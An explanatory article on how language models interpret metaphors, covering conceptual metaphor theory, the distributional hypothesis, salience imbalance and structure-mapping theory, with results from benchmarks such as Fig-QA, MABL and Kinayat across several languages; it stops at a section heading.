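# Metaphor comprehension by language models: world knowledge and mapping between domains

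## What are metaphors, and how do language models learn?

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. Someone who says "her commitment is as sturdy as oak" is using a physical property of wood to describe a person's commitment. If "plywood" replaces "oak", most English speakers will draw the opposite conclusion about her. Both examples come from *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Fig-QA, a test of about ten thousand such items. For each sentence, the test offers one correct and one incorrect conclusion, here "She was committed" and "She was uncommitted". People find the choice easy. Researchers use sentences of this kind to find out whether language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, can also choose correctly, and whether learning from text is enough for them to do so for the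 right reasons.

The target of a metaphor is the thing being described, here commitment, and the source is the thing used to describe it, here oak or plywood. (Philosophers and critics often say "tenor" and "vehicle", or "primary subject" and "secondary subject", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Metaphor* does.) A domain is a connected area of experience or knowledge, such as war, food or building materials. An attribute is a property of one thing, such as being sturdy or brown, while a relation links two or more things, as "orbits" does. (Liu and colleagues use "relation" more loosely, for whatever joins the two halves of the sentence, so they count "sturdy" as one.) Another Fig-QA item, "The atom is like a solar system", depends on a relation, because electrons go round a nucleus as planets go round a sun, and the sun's heat and colour are irrelevant. A metaphor can carry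 over an attribute by itself, but to carry over a relation it must match each thing linked in the source with something in the target, here the planets with the electrons and the sun with the nucleus.

Strictly speaking, the sentence about oak is a simile, because it makes the comparison explicit with "as". "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor in the narrow sense, because Romeo speaks of Juliet as if she were the sun, without a comparing word. Liu and colleagues add that a simile states the link between its two halves, while a metaphor usually leaves the reader to find it. With "Her commitment is plywood", the reader would have to work out that the point was sturdiness. But plenty of similes leave out the link too. "The pilot flew like a ballet dancer", also from Fig-QA, uses "like", but the reader still has to infer that the point is restraint. The linguists Israel, Harding and Tobin insist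 that simile and metaphor are separate figures, but grant that in both the hearer understands a target through a source. Tests of language models examine that shared step, so "metaphor" in the wide sense covers both.

Metaphors also differ in how familiar they are. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that figurative expressions occur about once every three sentences, and most of them, such as "spend an afternoon", go unnoticed. A conventional metaphor like this one is in common use, and dictionaries often list its figurative sense, so a reader can remember it like any other meaning of the word. A novel metaphor is one the interpreter has not met before and has to work out. Liu and colleagues therefore asked the crowdworkers who wrote Fig-QA for metaphors that would seldom appear in books or online but that people could still easily understand. Whether a metaphor is novel to a language model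 depends on its training text, which outsiders can seldom check.

Metaphor detection means deciding whether an expression is metaphorical, and interpretation means saying what it conveys. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (Leto, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "taxes burden the middle class". A detector only has to mark "burden" as metaphorical, while an interpreter has to work out the implications, for instance that high taxes cause the trouble and that the remedy is to reduce them. The earliest programs attempted interpretation with hand-written rules and knowledge. When researchers moved to training on large labelled collections, they focused more on detection because it suited the method better. Large language models have recently renewed interest in interpretation.

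A model that detects metaphors well in one collection of text can do much worse on another. Leto and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether particular verbs were metaphorical. On about 10,000 sentences from an existing labelled collection, its F1 score was 81.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged verbs that were really metaphorical with the share of metaphorical verbs that the model flagged. A classifier trained specially for the job scored 81.2, and random guessing scored 54.4. Because the model might have memorised the labels of a public collection, the researchers also tested it on 100 cases from tweets about immigration that nobody had labelled for metaphor before. The score fell to 64.2, which Leto and colleagues regard as good enough for their purposes. The drop doesn't prove memorisation, since tweets are also a different kind of text from the first collection,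 but it is a reason to be wary of a single high score. The survey of earlier work in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) leaves open whether success on metaphor tasks reflects understanding or shallow shortcuts.

### Conceptual metaphor

Unlike the sentence about oak, many metaphors belong to groups that share a pattern. Conceptual metaphor theory, which has influenced computational work more than any rival theory, starts from this observation. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), Lakoff and Johnson collected everyday English sentences about arguing, such as "Your claims are indefensible", "I demolished his argument" and "He shot down all of my arguments". They saw a single pattern in these sentences, which they wrote as ARGUMENT IS WAR. The pattern is the conceptual metaphor, a habit of understanding one domain in terms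 of another, and the individual sentences express it.

Lakoff, a linguist, and Johnson, a philosopher, held that the habit goes beyond vocabulary. People who argue treat each other as opponents, plan strategies and give up positions they can no longer hold, although no physical battle is taking place. To illustrate this, Lakoff and Johnson imagined a culture that sees an argument as a dance, with performers who aim at balance and grace. They suggested that we would probably not recognise what its people were doing as arguing.

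Lakoff's later work explains how one domain can structure another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of LOVE IS A JOURNEY, the lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, their common goals to the destination, and their difficulties to obstacles. Such a set of correspondences, called a cross-domain mapping, pairs elements of the source domain (journeys) with elements of the target domain (love) and preserves the relations among them. For example, a difficulty stands between lovers and their goals just as an obstacle stands between travellers and their destination. Someone who knows the mapping can understand "we're at a crossroads" and "we're spinning our wheels" without learning each phrase separately, and could probably understand a new one about a flat tyre.

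A mapping highlights some things and hides others. Thinking of taxes as a load to carry makes relief the obvious policy, but Leto and colleagues point out that thinking of them as an investment in a community changes the outlook on taxation. Mappings also vary between cultures. Lakoff and Johnson tie TIME IS MONEY, the metaphor behind talk of spending, wasting and budgeting time, to modern industrial societies that pay by the hour, and they note that some cultures do not think of time this way.

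The theory rests mainly on linguistic evidence, so it is unclear how much it proves about thought. A speaker who learned the phrase as a unit can call a claim indefensible without picturing a fortress. Psychologists have also proposed other accounts of how people understand metaphors, such as Dedre Gentner's structure mapping, which treats a novel metaphor as an analogy. Whichever account is right, these families of expressions appear in text, so a program trained on a great deal of English will often encounter the vocabulary of war in debates.

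### Learning by predicting words

A language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the phrase "so long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, while a word such as "of" is very unlikely. Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference seldom matters here. To write text, a model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and predicts again.

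A language model is a network of simple computing units whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. In a stage called pretraining, the training program gives the model real text and has it predict the next word. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats the process for the word after that. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

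Guessing the next word well requires more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", which continues with "flowers". A model that predicts such words correctly has learned, in some form, that roses and dahlias are kinds of flower. From "The room wasn't just big it was enormous" it can learn that "big" and "enormous" lie on one scale, with "enormous" further along. Nobody states these facts to the model, but the adjustments favour them because they help with prediction. Models also learn prejudices this way, as when one learns to follow "The professor said that" with "he".

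A language model represents each word or passage as an embedding, a list of numbers. The list can have hundreds of entries or more and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training tends to put words with similar meanings near each other. In one map that Jurafsky and Martin show, "sweet" is close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried" and "soup". Older methods gave each word one fixed point, even a word like "mouse" that has more than one meaning. In current models the embedding changes with the context, so "mouse" has different embeddings when it means the animal and when it means the computer device. Nearness in the space indicates that two words are related, but not, by itself, how they are related. A metaphor depends on the particular way two things are related, since an oak resembles steady commitment in one respect and almost no other.

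A model that can predict words can also score whole sentences. The rule is to multiply the probability of each word given all the words before it:

P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_{N−1})

Lecture slides from Princeton NLP (2026) give the probability of "the cat sat on the mat" as the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat", and so on. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" after it has 0.77, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each further word multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. Long sentences therefore come out as less probable than short ones simply because they have more words, so Liu and colleagues correct their scores for length.

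This gives researchers a way to test a model that cannot follow instructions. They join "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" to "She was committed" and then to "She was uncommitted", and see which passage the model assigns the higher probability. This measures how expected the words are, which is related to whether the conclusion follows but not the same. A common phrase, for example, scores well partly because it is common. The method also does not work for every model. BERT, an influential model from 2018, predicts hidden words from the text on both sides and gives no direct probability for a whole sentence, so Liu and colleagues had to train it further before it could choose an answer.

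A zero-shot test gives the model the task without any solved examples. A few-shot test includes a handful of solved examples in the prompt but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A fine-tuned model has had further training on examples of the task, which changes its parameters, and is then tested on new items. The meaning of "zero-shot" has shifted over time. The GPT-3 models that Liu and colleagues tested zero-shot were scored on sentence probabilities alone. The assistants of 2026 have gone through several more stages after pretraining, including instruction tuning on hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses. They have been trained extensively to answer questions and can be asked directly what the plywood sentence means, so zero-shot scores from the two periods don't measure quite the same thing.

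### The company words keep

The usual explanation for why predicting words teaches a model something about their meaning is the distributional hypothesis, which dates back to the 1950s and holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a reader who doesn't know the word "difficult" but sees it used with steep hills and decisions, where they have seen "hard" before. The reader can reasonably guess that the two words mean much the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "I just took my __ to the vet", where both "cat" and "dog" fit the gap. Learning from which words occur in which contexts, over large amounts of text, is called distributional exposure, and modern language models in effect do a very powerful form of it.

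The slogan for the idea comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) argues that Firth meant something broader than his modern admirers do. He thought the words that habitually appear near a word supply one of several kinds of meaning, and he always began his analysis from the situation in which people were speaking, including the objects around them and what they were doing. His American contemporary Zellig Harris held the narrower view that linguistics needs only the patterns among words. Even Harris warned that words can appear in the same context and differ in meaning. For example, someone can say "bumped into a pole" after a small accident or after meeting a Polish person by chance.

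Firth included the connection between words and perception, action or the things words refer to, but Harris left it out. This connection is now called grounding. A carpenter learns about plywood by cutting it, while a model trained only on text learns from sentences about plywood, some of them written by people who have cut it. Jurafsky and Martin accept that contact with the world, or with images, can make models more powerful, but they stress how much models have learned from text alone. In 2022, however, Liu and colleagues suspected that models trained only on text might fail to make sense of the physical world that metaphors draw on.

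The plywood sentence seems to require two things. The interpreter has to know that people regard oak as strong and plywood as cheaper and weaker. The interpreter also has to map the strength of a board to the constancy of a person, while ignoring the grain and the price. Either requirement might be smaller than it looks. A reader may need only a vague sense that oak is good and plywood is not, and a single attribute may carry over from wood to character without any larger system of correspondences. It is also unclear whether a program can meet whatever part of these requirements is real by learning which words occur together.

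## What must a reader know about the world to interpret a metaphor?

Most English speakers take "The computer is a turtle", a sentence from Fig-QA, to mean that the computer is slow. A reader first has to recall that turtles are slow, live a long time, have shells and lay eggs. The reader then rules out properties a computer cannot have, such as laying eggs. A computer can be slow and can also last for years, so the reader has to choose which property the speaker meant. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* uses this sentence to show how a peripheral property such as lifespan can complicate interpretation. Finally, the reader has to decide which end of the speed scale the speaker meant. Turtles are near the bottom, so the computer is slow, whereas the paired sentence, "The computer is a race car", means that it is fast.

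People may not go through these steps one at a time. In *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, Gentner and Clement (1988) likewise limit their account to how the meaning of a comparison follows from what people already know about its two terms, leaving aside real-time processing.

"The meteor was as bright as coal" names the property being compared, so the reader only needs to know how bright coal is. A lump of coal is black, so the meteor was not bright at all. A reader who thinks of coal burning in a grate will overestimate the meteor's brightness, and one who goes by the word "bright" alone will conclude that it shone. Liu and colleagues call sentences like this sarcastic, and found that they cause many of the errors of both people and models. In their example, "the girl was as bubbly as still water", "bubbly" suggests a vivacious girl, but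 still water has no bubbles, so the girl was bland.

Choosing the intended property of a metaphor depends heavily on context, and a test with two fixed answers mostly removes that choice. If a computer is fifteen years old and still works, its owner might call it a turtle to praise how long it has lasted. But Fig-QA's two answers are that it runs fast or that it runs slow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using the example "He hustles like he's a billionaire's son". Their answer is that he doesn't hustle at all, though the sentence could also mean that he makes money through his father's contacts. A model that answers the turtle item correctly has placed turtles on a scale of speed, but it might not have picked speed as the relevant property if the answers hadn't mentioned it.

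### Salience imbalance

Andrew Ortony's theory of salience imbalance (1979) offers a reason why slowness comes to mind before shells. A property is salient if it is prominent in people's idea of an object. Ortony proposed that the properties that matter in a metaphor are highly salient in the source and much less salient in the target. In "billboards are like warts", for example, ugliness is prominent in warts but not in billboards. In the literal comparison "billboards are like placards", the shared properties are prominent in both.

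Ortony started from Amos Tversky's 1977 model of similarity, which treats each object as a set of features. If A is the set of features of the target a, and B is the set of features of the source b, then:

similarity(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Features that both objects have (A ∩ B) raise the similarity, and features that only one has lower it. Tversky gave more weight to features that only the target has (α > β), so swapping the two objects can change the result. Ortony let the same feature have a different salience in each object. This fits the way metaphors change when reversed. Reversing "billboards are like warts" shifts the meaning from ugliness to something like prominent advertising, while reversing "billboards are like placards" leaves the meaning much the same.

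The theory explains why nobody thinks of eggs, but it explains less well why a reader picks slowness over long life, since both are prominent in turtles and neither is in computers. To choose, a reader also has to know that people judge computers by their speed, which is knowledge about the target. *Beyond Literal Similarity*, an early report version of Ortony's paper, discusses a similar objection from Verbrugge and McCarrell, who argued that the source does not simply transfer its salient properties to a passive target. The idea of a shared property also fits poorly with metaphors that tell the reader something new. A reader who has never met the woman with the plywood commitment doesn't already know of any weakness in it, even a low-salience one, and has to add that weakness to what they know of her. Ortony did allow that a metaphor could make a property of the target more prominent.

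Ortony and colleagues reported three studies of salience imbalance theory in *Salience, Similes, and the Asymmetry of Similarity* (1985). Participants cared more about the order of the terms in similes than in literal comparisons. They also rated the relevant properties as more salient in the source than in the target, and this difference seemed to be larger for similes. Gentner and Clement find the evidence for directionality persuasive, but they doubt that the studies show readers using salience to find the meaning. In one study the experimenters wrote the interpretations, and in another participants rated the properties after reading the simile, which could have made those properties seem more salient. A Purdue dissertation, *An Investigation of the Similarity and Contrast Models*, found that greater imbalance made a comparison seem more metaphorical but also a worse metaphor. The evidence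 therefore supports salience imbalance better as a description of what makes a comparison feel metaphorical than as a rule for interpreting metaphors.

Even so, the theory helps specify what a reader needs to know. An accurate list of facts about turtles would include their diet and breeding season, but the reader needs to know which of the facts people find striking.

### Four kinds of knowledge

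Liu and colleagues sorted the 1,146 sentences of the Fig-QA test set by the kind of everyday knowledge they require. A sentence can belong to several categories.

| Kind of knowledge | Share of test set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects: size, weight, materials, animals | 68.35% | A mattress as comfortable as sleeping on a cloud, or on rocks |
| Social: how people feel and react | 27.55% | As embarrassed as a child who forgot their homework, or who got an A |
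| Cultural: traditions, art, religion | 16.56% | As disastrous as the 1981 musical *Cats*, or the 2019 film of it |
| Visual: brightness, colour, vivid scenes | 14.73% | An argument with the clarity of crystal glass, or of sea fog |

The visual sentences are a subset of the object sentences. The other three shares add up to more than 112%, so some sentences need at least two kinds of knowledge. Three of the researchers divided the categories among themselves for labelling, so each share depends on one person's judgement and is less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

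Knowledge about objects is the most common kind, but some of it isn't knowledge of physical fact. People can't sleep on clouds, so the reader needs to know that English speakers treat clouds as a standard of softness. The *Cats* sentence instead depends on knowing how badly one film was received. The cultural sentences mostly concern American culture because all the crowdworkers lived in the United States.

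### Metaphors in seven languages

English speakers say that something warmed their heart, while Hindi speakers can describe happiness as coldness spreading in the heart, perhaps because cold is more welcome in a hot climate. Both groups know what cold feels like, but they attach different values to it. *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (Kabra, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MABL, a test of how well language models handle such differences.

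The researchers first tried translating Fig-QA by machine. They checked 100 translated sentences in each of three languages and judged that, apart from any translation errors, 17% of the French, 17% of the Japanese and 20% of the Hindi sentences would make little sense in the culture concerned. In one Fig-QA sentence, "it's as classic as pancakes for breakfast" means that something is very classic. Most people in Japan don't see pancakes as a traditional breakfast, so for them the opposite answer would be better even if the translation were perfect.

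Kabra and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian, Javanese, Kannada, Sundanese, Swahili and Yoruba to write new sentences. As in Fig-QA, the writers produced pairs that began with the same words but had different meanings, along with a literal version of each. They worked without the English prompt words that Fig-QA's writers had used. A separate group of fluent speakers checked the results. The collection has 6,366 expressions.

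The sources in these metaphors vary a great deal between languages. After translation into English, only six appeared in every language, including English: sky, ant, ocean, fire, sun and day. Hindi writers used samosas and gulkand (a sweet preserve of rose petals), Indonesian writers durians, and Swahili writers baobabs. Languages from the same region tended to share more sources, but even Hindi and Kannada, the closest pair, shared fewer than 10% of their combined sources. English overlapped most with Swahili, partly because both sets contain Christian references such as King Solomon. The low overlap probably exaggerates the differences between cultures, because only two or three people wrote the sentences for each language, and "seasonal rain" and "rainy season" counted as different sources.

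Kabra and colleagues trained several models on the English sentences and tested them on the other languages. Guessing between the two possible answers gives 50%. The table shows the results for their best model, XLM-R large, which dates from 2019. It also shows newer scores from *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models* (Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven models on 200 sentences per language.

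| Language | XLM-R large, original language (%) | XLM-R large, translated into English (%) | Best result from the 2024 models, original language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5 | – | 94.3 |
| Indonesian | 78.1 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Hindi | 67.6 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Javanese | 60.9 | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| Sundanese | 60.4 | 70.1 | 76.8 |
| Swahili | 58.2 | 75.3 | 78.8 |
| Kannada | 58.1 | 63.7 | 61.9 |

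Translating the metaphors into English helps separate two causes of failure, weakness in the language and unfamiliarity with the concepts. If the model were only weak in the language, translation should raise its score to the English level. In Swahili, translation closed about 17 points of the 23-point gap. In Hindi it closed almost none, and the model stayed about 14 points behind. Kabra and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to unfamiliar concepts in the metaphors, and except in Swahili this was generally the larger part of the original gap. They concede that translation errors inflate the remaining gap. These errors could be numerous, since 40% of the Hindi translations were wrong in the pilot, which translated from English into Hindi.

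Another result from Kabra and colleagues doesn't fit the cultural explanation very neatly. XLM-R large scored 61.7% on the sentences that native speakers had marked as needing cultural knowledge, only slightly below its 64.0% overall. The labels may explain this, since people tend to regard the facts of their own culture as common sense. The researchers noticed that the native speakers had left some culture-specific terms unmarked in every language.

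By 2024 the scores were much higher, but the gaps between languages remained. Each figure in the last column is the best of fourteen results (seven models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step), which makes the models look better than they typically were. Khoshtab and colleagues couldn't get native speakers to check the data for the less widely used languages, so faulty sentences may explain part of the low Kannada score. Both sets of models are well behind those of late 2026, so the table is evidence of where the difficulties lay, not of how large they are now.

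In some of the 2024 failures, the model had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 60.6% in Javanese when it answered directly, and 78.3% when it was given one worked example and asked to explain the simile first. One example can't teach a model much about Java, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge. In Kannada the same changes added only about five points. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on inferences about life in eight Southeast Asian countries, rather than on metaphor. Their findings were closer to the Kannada result: step-by-step reasoning helped little, and they traced the failures mainly to missing local knowledge.

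### Idioms and proverbs

Much of the newer work on culturally local language uses idioms and proverbs, which test something different. Khoshtab and colleagues define an idiom as a fixed phrase whose meaning cannot be inferred from its parts, such as "kick the bucket". Knowing about buckets doesn't help anyone understand it. Speakers learn the phrase and its meaning together, as they learn a word, so the steps for interpreting the turtle sentence hardly apply.

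Knowledge of the world can suggest a meaning for a proverb without supplying the accepted one. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Egyptian proverb "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers". Water-sellers used to live together, and newcomers made the mistake of trying to sell there. A reader who has never heard the proverb could guess that it warns against a pointless trade, but its accepted meaning is that one shouldn't try to outsmart experts, and a reader has to learn that from other people.

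Attia and colleagues built Kinayat, a collection of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a book published in 1949. They asked 22 models to choose between a correct and an incorrect explanation of each idiom, and did the same with proverbs. On average the models scored 90.9% on English proverbs, 86.6% on Arabic proverbs and 76.3% on the Egyptian idioms. On 150 of the more familiar idioms, the three best models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, reached 95.3%. The average on those 150 was 78.5% when the models chose an explanation, but 64.5% when they had to pick the idiom that suited a given sentence. The best score on that second task was 85.3%.

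Attia and colleagues suggest that proverbs were easier than idioms because their wording hardly varies, so models could memorise them from training text. To measure memorisation, they removed the last word of each proverb and asked the models to supply it. The models did so for 75.4% of the English proverbs but only 10.7% of the Arabic ones. Attia and colleagues infer that the models could interpret the Arabic proverbs without relying on memory. That is possible, but the models may have learned a proverb's meaning without its exact wording, just as a person can forget the wording and remember the meaning. The models may also have ruled out some wrong explanations because they were implausible, a weakness of the format that the researchers tried to reduce.

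In widely used languages, models interpret proverbs and idioms more accurately than similes. The best model in Khoshtab and colleagues' study averaged 95.0% on proverbs and idioms and 71.1% on similes. The researchers think proverb and idiom tests are close to saturated in many languages because the phrases and their explanations are in the training data. Results for less widely used languages are worse. Das, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *When Meaning Isn't Literal*, report systematic failures on a set of 3,533 Hindi, Bengali and Thai idioms. *WISDOM* (2026) covers more languages, with 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties. But a larger collection doesn't remove the basic limitation that *ADAGE* (2026) identifies, which is that most proverb tests check whether a model can retrieve a meaning and few check whether it can apply that meaning to a new situation.

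### When an association is enough

Liu and colleagues speak of the knowledge that their sentences require, but they sorted the sentences by topic, so the share on each topic doesn't settle whether a reader needs real knowledge of oak or only a loose association between words. Someone who had never seen a tree could have noticed that English speakers use "oak" alongside "sturdy" and "strong". "Strong" and "committed" are both words of praise, so they would choose "She was committed". The mattress sentence is easier still, because people associate clouds with comfort and rocks with discomfort.

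Liu and colleagues chose the paired format partly to guard against memorised word associations. A reader who looks only at "Her commitment is as sturdy as" can't get both halves right, because those words are the same in each and the answers are opposite. A reader who looks at the last word can still use word associations, because "oak" and "plywood" have different ones. This isn't necessarily an illegitimate way to interpret a metaphor, since Liu and colleagues cite research on second-language learners, who mostly work out an unfamiliar idiom from its context or from word associations.

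Word associations become unreliable when the words in a sentence suggest conflicting meanings. If a meteor is called "as bright as coal", "bright" suggests a bright meteor and "coal" a dark one, so a reader who relies only on associations could choose either. To choose correctly, the reader must understand that the phrase compares the meteor's brightness to coal's, but needs to know only that coal is black. Language models are prone to this kind of mistake. *Probing Semantic Alignment* cites a 2023 finding by Wachowiak and Gromann that a strongly associated word can override the context, as when "arm" leads a model to a reading about war.

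Associations can also be wrong for the audience. Linking pancakes with a classic breakfast helps an American reader but misleads a Japanese one. A model that learned mostly from American text could make this link strongly and still give the wrong answer in Japanese, because it doesn't know whose breakfast the speaker has in mind.

To interpret other sentences, a reader needs facts that no single word brings to mind. Fig-QA contains the pair "Life is as easy as kindergarten for a high school senior" and "Life is as easy as kindergarten for a newborn". The first means that life is basic, and the second that it is beyond comprehension. "Easy" and "kindergarten" appear in both, and newborns have no particular association with difficulty. The reader has to know roughly what children do in kindergarten and what a newborn can do, and compare the two. Few people will have written down that a newborn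 would fail at kindergarten, but anyone who knows about newborns and kindergartens can work it out.

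## Does interpretation require mapping relations between domains?

A reader who has worked out that a newborn couldn't cope with kindergarten still has to apply this to life. The newborn corresponds to a person, kindergarten corresponds to life, and the person copes with life about as well as the newborn would with kindergarten. This is a small cross-domain mapping that carries over a relation between two things. "She's a giraffe" seems not to need such a mapping, since the reader only has to carry over tallness. Researchers disagree about how many metaphors are of each kind.

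### Structure-mapping theory

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) set out structure-mapping theory, which treats relations as central to analogy. Gentner began with a weakness in Tversky's feature-based account of similarity: many shared and differing features have no effect on how good an analogy is. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to power something else. The comparison is no stronger because both tend to be cylindrical, and no weaker because they differ in size and colour. Likewise, only the relation "twice as great as" matters in "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", so it is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

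Gentner represents knowledge as predicates, which are statements with slots for the things they describe. An attribute such as LARGE(x) has one slot, and a relation such as COLLIDE(x, y) has two or more. A higher-order relation has whole statements in its slots. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x's collision with y made y strike z. To interpret a comparison, the reader pairs objects in the source with objects in the target, then copies statements about the source to the target, replacing each source object with its pair. The reader discards attributes and tries to keep relations. Among relations, the reader should prefer those that belong to a connected system, especially one held together by higher-order relations such as CAUSE. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle.

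*The Career of Metaphor* (Bowdle and Gentner, 2005) describes two further conditions that keep the mapping consistent. One-to-one correspondence means that each element of one domain pairs with at most one element of the other. Parallel connectivity means that when two relations match, the things they relate must also match.

### An atom as a solar system, and as a cloud

Gentner's main example is "The atom is like a solar system." The table lists some things a reader may know about the solar system and whether each one carries over to the atom.

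| Solar system | Atom | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|
| YELLOW(sun) | YELLOW(nucleus) | No: attribute |
| HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) | HOTTER THAN(nucleus, electron) | No: isolated relation |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) | MORE MASSIVE THAN(nucleus, electron) | Yes |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) | Yes |
| REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) | REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus) | Yes |
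| CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)] | CAUSE[ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus)] | Yes: higher-order relation |

Once the two REVOLVES AROUND statements match, parallel connectivity pairs the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus. Gentner also allows a reader to start with the pairs and find the relations afterwards.

HOTTER THAN and MORE MASSIVE THAN look alike, since each compares the sun with a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a system in which changing one relation changes the others. Physics expresses the system as an equation:

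F = G mₛ mₚ / R² = mₚ aₚ = mₛ aₛ

F is the gravitational force, G is a constant, mₛ and mₚ are the masses of the sun and the planet, R is the distance between them, and aₛ and aₚ are their accelerations. The planet goes round the sun because the same force acts on both bodies and the lighter one accelerates more. If the planet were heavier, the sun would go round it. An equation of the same form holds for the electrical force in the atom, with charges in place of masses in the fraction. Temperature appears in neither equation, so the reader has no reason to map it onto the atom. Gentner assumes only that readers have some sense that force, mass and motion depend on each other, not that they know the equations.

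The analogy between an atom and the solar system still means that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, although physicists gave up that idea long ago. Gentner separates interpreting an analogy from deciding whether to accept it, and compares this with "Man bites dog", which a reader can understand without finding it plausible.

If "cloud" replaces "solar system", most of the correspondences in the table no longer hold. A cloud in the sky has no central body and nothing that revolves, so nothing in it matches the nucleus or the electron, and the relations ATTRACTS and REVOLVES AROUND have no counterpart either. Most readers are left with an attribute, such as DIFFUSE(cloud), and will conclude that an atom is hazy and has no sharp edge. A reader who has studied chemistry can match the droplets to the places where an electron might turn up, and the thicker parts of the cloud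 to the places where it is more likely to be. This reading maps one relation, DENSER THAN, onto another, MORE LIKELY THAN. How much mapping the sentence requires therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows about atoms.

### Where new information comes from

Ortony's theory of salience imbalance had trouble explaining metaphors that tell the reader something new. Structure-mapping theory explains them through candidate inferences. Once part of the source matches the target, the reader proposes that other statements connected to the matching part are also true of the target.

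Bowdle and Gentner illustrate this with "Socrates was a midwife", which goes back to Plato. The reader knows that a midwife helps a mother produce a child, and that Socrates helped students produce ideas. The relations "helps" and "produce" match, so midwife corresponds to Socrates, mother to student and child to idea. The reader also knows that a child develops gradually inside its mother before the midwife arrives. This fact is connected to the matched relations but has no counterpart yet in the reader's knowledge of Socrates, so the reader carries it over and infers that the ideas had been growing in the students all along. Readers do not carry over every fact they know about the source. Nobody takes "The mind is a computer" to mean that minds become obsolete within a few years, though computers are well known to do so. Bowdle and Gentner's explanation is that this fact is not connected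 to the matching relations.

A candidate inference is a guess that has to be checked. According to Gentner's entry *Analogy* (2025), it must be consistent with the rest of the mapping and with what the reader knows about the target, and, when the reader has a goal, it should bear on that goal.

Most researchers on analogy now agree that people align relations in roughly this way, but some apply the conditions more loosely. Our solar system has eight planets and a hydrogen atom has one electron, so the planets and electron can't be matched one-to-one unless the reader groups the planets together. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, by Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), describes a proposal by Holyoak and Thagard that readers favor one-to-one matches but don't require them. In this proposal, similarity of meaning and the purpose of the comparison also influence how readers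 match the two domains.

Structure-mapping theory explains more about what a finished interpretation looks like than about how a reader arrives at two descriptions that match. In ordinary English, students "realise" ideas and mothers "give birth to" children, and these relations match only after someone has described both as "produce". Bowdle and Gentner call this step rerepresentation and suggest that people drop the details that differ until something identical remains. But choosing the right abstraction is a large part of understanding the metaphor, and whoever writes out an example in predicates has usually understood it already.

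There is evidence that people favour relations when they interpret comparisons. In studies that Gentner describes, participants wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges who didn't know the purpose of the study rated each assertion as an attribute or a relation. Relations predominated in the interpretations, but not in the same participants' descriptions of the objects. Participants also rated as most apt the comparisons for which they had written the most relational information. Later work found the same preference for "Tree trunks are drinking straws", which would have been easy to explain by the objects' similar shapes. These studies measured written explanations, and people may interpret a comparison more fully when asked to explain it than when reading it.

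Gentner never claimed that every metaphor maps relations. Some do, as when A. E. Housman wrote that he could "no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat". The comparison depends on how the terrier is related to the rat, not on any resemblance between the poet and a terrier or between poetry and a rat. On Gentner's reading, "Juliet is the sun" is also mainly relational, because it means that she appears above Romeo and brings him hope, though it may convey her beauty as well. But "She's a giraffe" carries over one striking attribute, and "a deep idea" relies on a conventional match between two scales.

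### Metaphor as category inclusion

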